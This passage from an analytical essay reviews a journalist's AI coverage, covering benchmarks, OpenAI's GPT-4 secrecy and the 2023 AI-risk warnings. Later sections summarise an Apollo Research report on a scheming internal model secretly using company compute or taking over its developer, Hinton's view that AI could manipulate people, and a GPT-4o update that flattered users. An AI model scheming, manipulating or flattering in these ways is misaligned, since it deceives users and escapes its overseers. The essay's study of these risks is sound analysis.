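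Two readers answered the essay within days. Rovira (2022), in *Is AI Intelligent?*, agreed that most people care only about outcomes, but thought the deeper problem was that nobody can define human intelligence. That makes it hard to certify a machine as intelligent, but it is less of a problem for Marcus, since researchers can still test whether a machine can handle an unfamiliar task. Romero (2022), in *AI's Destiny Was Never Intelligence*, took Ray's argument further, writing that the original quest was doomed because a more enticing prize would inevitably distract people.

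The essay's second half has aged better. Ray noticed that people used to dismiss each advance as not real intelligence, but now called almost anything intelligent. He expected "the empty rhetoric of intelligence" to spread as serious interest faded. His example was a Fast Company article in which a computer executive and a retired general wrote that AI "convincingly replicates the unique capabilities of the human mind". Ray called their claims wildly exaggerated, and he was right about the systems of 2022. ChatGPT appeared a month later, and people began to argue routinely about the question he thought was fading.

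### Reasoning, benchmarks and agents

By 2025 models were passing the tests that GPT-3 had failed. *With AI models clobbering every benchmark, it's time for human evaluation* (2025), another article whose copies have no byline, argues that automatic tests have become a poor guide to a model's value. Its best source is a paper by the physician Adam Rodman and colleagues, who wrote that models now easily pass MedQA, a test of medical questions, but that the results don't show what matters in a clinic. They wanted researchers to watch doctors and patients work with the systems, or role-play doing so, even though this is much slower.

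The article then treats several different uses of people as one trend. Google promoted its Gemma 3 model with Elo scores, which come from a chess rating system. People compare two models' answers, and a model rated d points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the comparisons. A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64% of them. These scores measure which answers people like. A month after the article appeared, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and partly blamed its use of their thumbs-up ratings in training.

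The article's other example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet and his colleagues tested on more than 400 members of the public in San Diego. They looked for puzzles that at least two people could solve within two attempts. People set the difficulty, but a computer still marks the answers, so ARC-AGI-2 is an odd example of human evaluation replacing automatic tests. The article also says o3-mini was the first language model to beat a human score on the original ARC-AGI, but the much larger o3 did that.

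Later in 2025 the dispute moved to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *AI's not 'reasoning' at all*, a press notice from Arizona State University's Fulton Schools of Engineering, lists what appears to be an article by Ray about a study by Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues there. The full headline says the team "debunked the industry hype". According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, the researchers called such reasoning "a brittle mirage" that breaks down on unfamiliar data.

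The word "debunked" is too strong. Zhao's group trained very small models from scratch on artificial puzzles, such as moving every letter of a string thirteen places along the alphabet, and then tested them on new combinations, lengths and formats. This gave the researchers complete control over what a model was trained on, which nobody outside the companies has with commercial models. But the result may not carry over to models many thousands of times larger. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected to the whole debate, calling whether the models are "really" reasoning "the least interesting question possible". Ray had described a similar indifference in 2022.

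Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) covers the dispute up to this July. Apple found that reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles, and shortly afterwards such models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute then showed that models could do very well even on carefully designed benchmarks, which revived the question of how they get their answers.

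*AI agents are fast, loose and out of control, MIT study finds* (2026), in circulation by 21 February, is about programs that act on a user's behalf. The piece, again without a byline, opens with OpenClaw, software whose agents can send and receive a person's email and whose security flaws could let an attacker take over the computer. The writer calls the agents' capabilities "wild" and does not question them. The writer worries instead about how little anyone understands the agents' advantages and risks, citing a large survey by researchers at MIT and other institutions.

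If these pieces are Ray's, his standard of proof has risen. In 2019 and 2020 a few bad answers or a failed test counted against a system, and in 2025 a passed test no longer counted for much. This is partly the goalpost-moving McCorduck described, but it is also reasonable, since a test that every leading model passes can't distinguish between them. The sources have also changed, from the reviewer's own experiments and the developers' papers to studies by outside researchers. Such studies are better evidence than a few typed prompts, although a writer looking for a sceptical one can always find it.

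### The early verdicts against the results of 2026

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues (2025) in *ARC-AGI-2*. GPT-6.2 Astra has now scored 95.8%. In the test's successor, ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) in *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup.

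Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 reviewer's suspicion that neural networks might need a fundamentally different approach to handle cause and effect. The narrower forecast, that predicting words is not enough "on its own", is still defensible because OpenAI no longer relies on prediction alone. None of this makes the original verdict wrong, because the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 did write nonsense.

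Ray's forecast about Gato was better than his headline. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 used the same basic idea, writing a robot's movements as tokens so that a model trained on text and images could produce them. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That isn't comparable with Gato's 50%, which came from a real arm doing one task after training on robot data. The result shows that a general model can now control a simulated body, but still fails often. De Freitas was right that larger general models would go much further, but the developers also changed how they trained them, so scale alone doesn't explain the improvement.

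Mistakes of the kind ZDNET collected in 2020 are now rare, but they still happen. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%. Some fall is inevitable, since a model that erred at random on 3% of answers would get only 91% of questions right three times out of three. But a business using the model still has to deal with the lower reliability, so LeCun's point about brittleness has remained relevant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. Describing pictures was also a weak point for Gato in 2022, as was conversation.

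## How did Ray cover OpenAI's secrecy and the 2023 warnings about AI?

When Ray judged GPT-3 and Gato, he relied heavily on their developers' papers, which gave each model's size and described its training data. OpenAI broke with that practice on 14 March 2023, when it released GPT-4 with a 98-page report that did neither. ZDNET ran two articles that week about the turn to secrecy. Copies of both lack a byline, but there is fairly good evidence that Ray wrote one.

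### What OpenAI withheld

In *With GPT-4, OpenAI opts for secrecy versus disclosure* (2023), the writer compares the report with the custom among AI researchers of publishing enough detail for others to learn from. OpenAI withheld:

- the architecture, meaning how the artificial neurons are arranged, and the number of parameters
- the hardware and the amount of computing used in training
- how it put together the training data
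- the training method

OpenAI gave two reasons for its secrecy, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It described GPT-4's construction in only two sentences, as a Transformer that it trained to predict the next token using public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. Ray writes that a casual observer could have guessed as much.

Ray reviews OpenAI's earlier models to show how far the company had moved away from openness. He wrongly says that OpenAI offered no source code for the first GPT. OpenAI had published both the code and the trained model, so its openness declined more steeply than ZDNET described.

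| Model | Parameters | What outsiders got at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | Design, code and trained model |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | Design and a small version of the model |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Design, and use through a cloud service with a waitlist |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | Use through paid ChatGPT, and almost nothing on the design |

The writer goes too far in concluding that the paper "discloses none of the research". In the report, OpenAI (2023) describes how it predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It assumed that a model's error L falls with the computing C used in training according to

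L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where b is negative and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the curve predicted GPT-4's error accurately. That was a real research result. But OpenAI expressed every C as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so outsiders could see that the method worked without learning how much computing GPT-4 had taken. Figures such as Contrary Research's 25,000 chips are therefore estimates.

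ZDNET printed OpenAI's two reasons for secrecy, competition and safety, without asking which mattered more. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment". He also made a safety argument to The Verge's Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, saying OpenAI had been wrong to share so much because it made no sense to give away something that would become extremely powerful.

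### Bengio's case against secrecy

The other March article, *ChatGPT's success could prompt a damaging swing to secrecy in AI* (2023), reports an online talk by Bengio to a small group of journalists and executives. Ray probably wrote it, because it introduces the host company in the same words as *Why open source is essential to allaying AI fears* (2023), which covers another talk in the series and has illustrations credited to "Tiernan Ray via Stable Diffusion".

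Bengio spoke the week before GPT-4 came out, so he was predicting secrecy rather than reacting to OpenAI's decision. His reasoning went as follows:

1. Companies used to keep their research secret. Academics who moved into industry brought the habit of publishing with them.
2. ChatGPT's success would set off a "gold rush", and market pressure would weaken that habit.
3. AI laboratories build on one another's code and ideas. There are patents, but "the actual meat" is in the papers.
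4. If companies stop publishing, ideas take longer to spread and the technology advances more slowly.
5. Companies racing to catch up may release products with less care, while secrecy hides the harm from the public. A bad enough failure could turn people against the whole industry.

LeCun had raised the same worry in February, in a tweet that ZDNET quotes. He wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and perhaps Google were publishing considerably less, and asked how this would affect scientific progress.

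The third and fourth steps are an argument for faster progress. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing dangerously fast could accept both and conclude instead that withholding papers helps by slowing it down. The fifth step doesn't have this problem, because careless products are bad whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

The strength of the safety case for secrecy depends on what a company withholds. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to speak about the dangers of AI, argued that people are more likely to exploit the technology if its code is freely available online, according to Tech Monitor. This is a strong reason to withhold a finished model's parameters, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

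The risk of misuse is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of parameters or a description of the training data, which are no use to a fraudster. A rival with a large data centre might use them to catch up, which would speed up the AI race, but that safety concern is hard to separate from OpenAI's commercial interest. Withholding the data also harms safety, because outsiders can't check whether the training text included a benchmark's questions. A model that has already seen the questions will look more capable and more reliable than it is.

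In October 2023 ZDNET returned to the subject with *There's big risk in not knowing what OpenAI is building*, again without a confirmed byline. The article covers a paper by Emanuele La Malfa of Oxford and colleagues on models that customers can use only through a company's servers. The researchers complained that "the most potent and risky models are also the most difficult to analyze".

La Malfa's group wanted companies to show their source code at least to auditors, with limits on sharing it. They also asked companies to keep old models available and to publish a hash of each version's parameters. A hash is a short string computed from the parameters, and it changes if any parameter does. A researcher who got a different answer a week later could then tell whether the company had changed the model or the difference came from randomness in how the model picks words. Publishing hashes is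 the best proposal in the article, because a hash reveals nothing about a model's design and neither of OpenAI's reasons for secrecy applies to it.

Ray's May article on open source gives the commercial argument for disclosure. Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of the image-generator company Stability AI, said that hospitals, schools and banks would never trust their private data to a model they couldn't inspect. This argument conflates privacy with transparency. A hospital can keep its records private by running the model on its own computers once it has the parameters, but it also needs the training data to know what the model learned from. Mostaque promised versions that would document that data too.

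Ray made Mostaque's interest clear by quoting him on the "very large arbitrage opportunity" in being open while others were closed. But nobody in the article raises Hinton's objection about misuse, although it applies directly to a company that gives its models away.

OpenAI remained secretive over the following year. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a transparency report on GPT-4, gave the company a zero on disclosure of its training data's size and cited the same sentence from the GPT-4 report to explain the score.

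### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wrote that AI with "human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity" and that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race. Bengio signed it, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Gary Marcus. News coverage led with Elon Musk's name, as in Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023). Musk had co-founded OpenAI and says he chose its name because he wanted it to publish all its research.

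The Future of Life Institute soon clarified in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wanted a pause on training models "larger than GPT-4", not a ban on other AI research or on products already on sale. OpenAI's secrecy made the proposal harder to carry out. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor the computing power used to train it, so nobody outside the company could say what the limit was.

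The extinction statement followed on 30 May. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. The statement contains no specific demands, which helps explain why Altman could sign it after not signing the pause letter.

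No known article by Ray covers either document or the sceptics' replies. That is weak evidence that he wrote none, because many of ZDNET's original articles are hard to find. Other ZDNET reporters also covered AI, so the site's unsigned coverage of the letter or the statement can't be assumed to be his. Mostaque also signed the pause letter, but Ray's article about him, published six weeks later under a headline about AI fears, doesn't mention the letter. The fears in that article are business customers' worries about problems such as wrong answers, bias and copyright infringement.

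Ray probably did report Bengio's thinking two weeks before he signed. Bengio later told WNYC Studios that the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had risen unexpectedly fast, that such systems might disrupt democracies in the short term, and that people might lose control of more advanced ones in the coming years. He had already said some of this in the March talk, where he called the fuss over ChatGPT "a wake up call" for governments and companies that hadn't seen such powerful systems coming, and worried that the race would make companies careless.

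ZDNET's account of the talk does not mention loss of control, and it presents slower progress as a drawback of secrecy, whereas the letter's signatories wanted the most advanced work to stop for a while. The two positions are compatible, since Bengio told WNYC that he had asked for a pause only on very powerful systems, and a researcher can want ordinary findings to circulate freely while the largest training runs wait. But some findings make the largest runs easier, and Bengio does not say in the March article what to do with those.

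LeCun shared Bengio's dislike of secrecy but refused to sign the pause letter, saying he disagreed with its premise. Someone can therefore share the worry about closed research that ZDNET reported in March without accepting the later warnings.

### The sceptics and the replies to them

Marcus had signed the pause letter because he was worried about mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that companies deploy widely. He thought this danger did not depend on machines becoming superintelligent. He did not sign the extinction statement. In an interview with the news agency AFP that June, he said extinction didn't concern him much for the time being because "the scenarios are not that concrete". He could imagine someone using AI to manipulate financial markets, a government blaming the wrong country, and the dispute escalating into nuclear war. He considered that very serious, but doubted it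 would kill everyone. He also thought it fair to ask why people who believed AI posed an existential risk were building it.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, described a similar difficulty in *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter the following week. He wrote that he respected Bengio and Hinton but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

Bengio had tried to supply the missing steps a week before the statement, in his essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023). He argued that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle match them. A computer that learned as well as a person would then overtake people, because it could be copied and could share what it learned at high speed. If someone gave such a system goals and let it act by itself, it could cause a catastrophe unless its goals properly included human wellbeing, and nobody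 knows how to guarantee that. Hinton suggested that a program with no body could get people to act for it. Fortune (2023) reported in May that he said machines would learn to manipulate people from novels and Machiavelli, and "can certainly get us to pull levers".

This answers Marcus in part, because the argument shows which assumptions a critic would have to reject. But it includes no dates or particular chain of events, which is what he had asked for. The signatories can fairly reply that nobody can specify in advance the moves of something cleverer than themselves, but that reply would protect the prediction from almost any evidence. Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but didn't think it helped simply to say "We're doomed".

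The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected to the statement's priorities. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they argued that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it, and that prioritizing rogue machines lets those people present themselves as everyone else's protectors. They wanted strong institutions to deal with the harm AI was already doing, and expected the same institutions to be useful if worse dangers appeared.

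Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied to such critics that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to address only present harms or only future ones. He was right that the two concerns don't exclude each other. Lazar and his co-authors still had a point about who was signing, because three of the most prominent signatories ran the companies in question and the statement didn't commit them to anything. Bengio was on both sides of this argument, since his fears for democracy and his complaint to reporters that secrecy hides harms are also concerns about the people in charge.

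He has since turned to research on the problem, launching the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. It is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One intended use is to check AI agents. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm and block it if that probability is above a set limit. The check depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and someone still has to decide what counts as harm.

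### Secrecy and risk in the later articles

In April 2025, ZDNET covered secrecy and AI risk together in *Researchers sound alarm* (2025). Copies of the article have no byline, and nothing else firmly links it to Ray. It covers *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) from the safety organisation Apollo Research, which ZDNET calls "Apollo Group".

The report is about AI that companies use internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A company could use its best model to work on designing the next one, then use that better model to work on the one after. Staff would find it harder and harder to keep up. A model that was "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, could use the company's computers for hidden projects of its own. Or the model might follow instructions and give its owners more power than a government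 has. If the gains came from better software, the company wouldn't need to build conspicuous new data centres, and outsiders might not notice the gains.

Charlotte Stix and her colleagues want companies to monitor for scheming, limit who can use the strongest internal models, and tell selected government agencies what those models can do. Companies might agree to this in exchange for energy supplies or help with security.

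Ray welcomes the report as more concrete than most talk of superintelligence, but makes two objections. One is that businesses were still struggling to automate call centres. That doesn't count against the report, which is about AI laboratories, where the work is largely programming and a computer can check much of the result.

The other objection is that powerful companies still run out of money and make bad decisions, and that much of what they do efficiently is waste. This is a reasonable doubt about a company coming to dominate the economy, but it doesn't address the scenario in which a scheming model takes over the company itself. A stronger objection would have been about bottlenecks. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster.

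Ray discloses that ZDNET's parent company, Ziff Davis, was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. He ends the article by telling readers that Apollo accepts donations and seems "a worthwhile endeavor", which is odd in a news report about Apollo's own research.

Apollo now has access inside OpenAI. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced in November that it had reached agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This is close to what La Malfa's group proposed in 2023, and it partly fulfils the promise in the GPT-4 report to give more technical details to third parties. Bengio's main complaint was that other researchers had lost access, and they still depend on what the assessors can publish.

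The 2025 articles that are certainly Ray's deal with more ordinary dangers. The media database Prowly lists his ZDNET work from the second half of that year with one-line summaries. He covered a study in which AI software seemed to make doctors less attentive, another on patients who trusted a machine's medical advice over a doctor's even when the machine was wrong, and an OpenAI customer-support bot that invented facts about what ChatGPT could do. These articles, and the unsigned February 2026 article on poorly understood AI agents, are closer to Marcus's worry about unreliable systems in wide use than to Bengio's about losing control.
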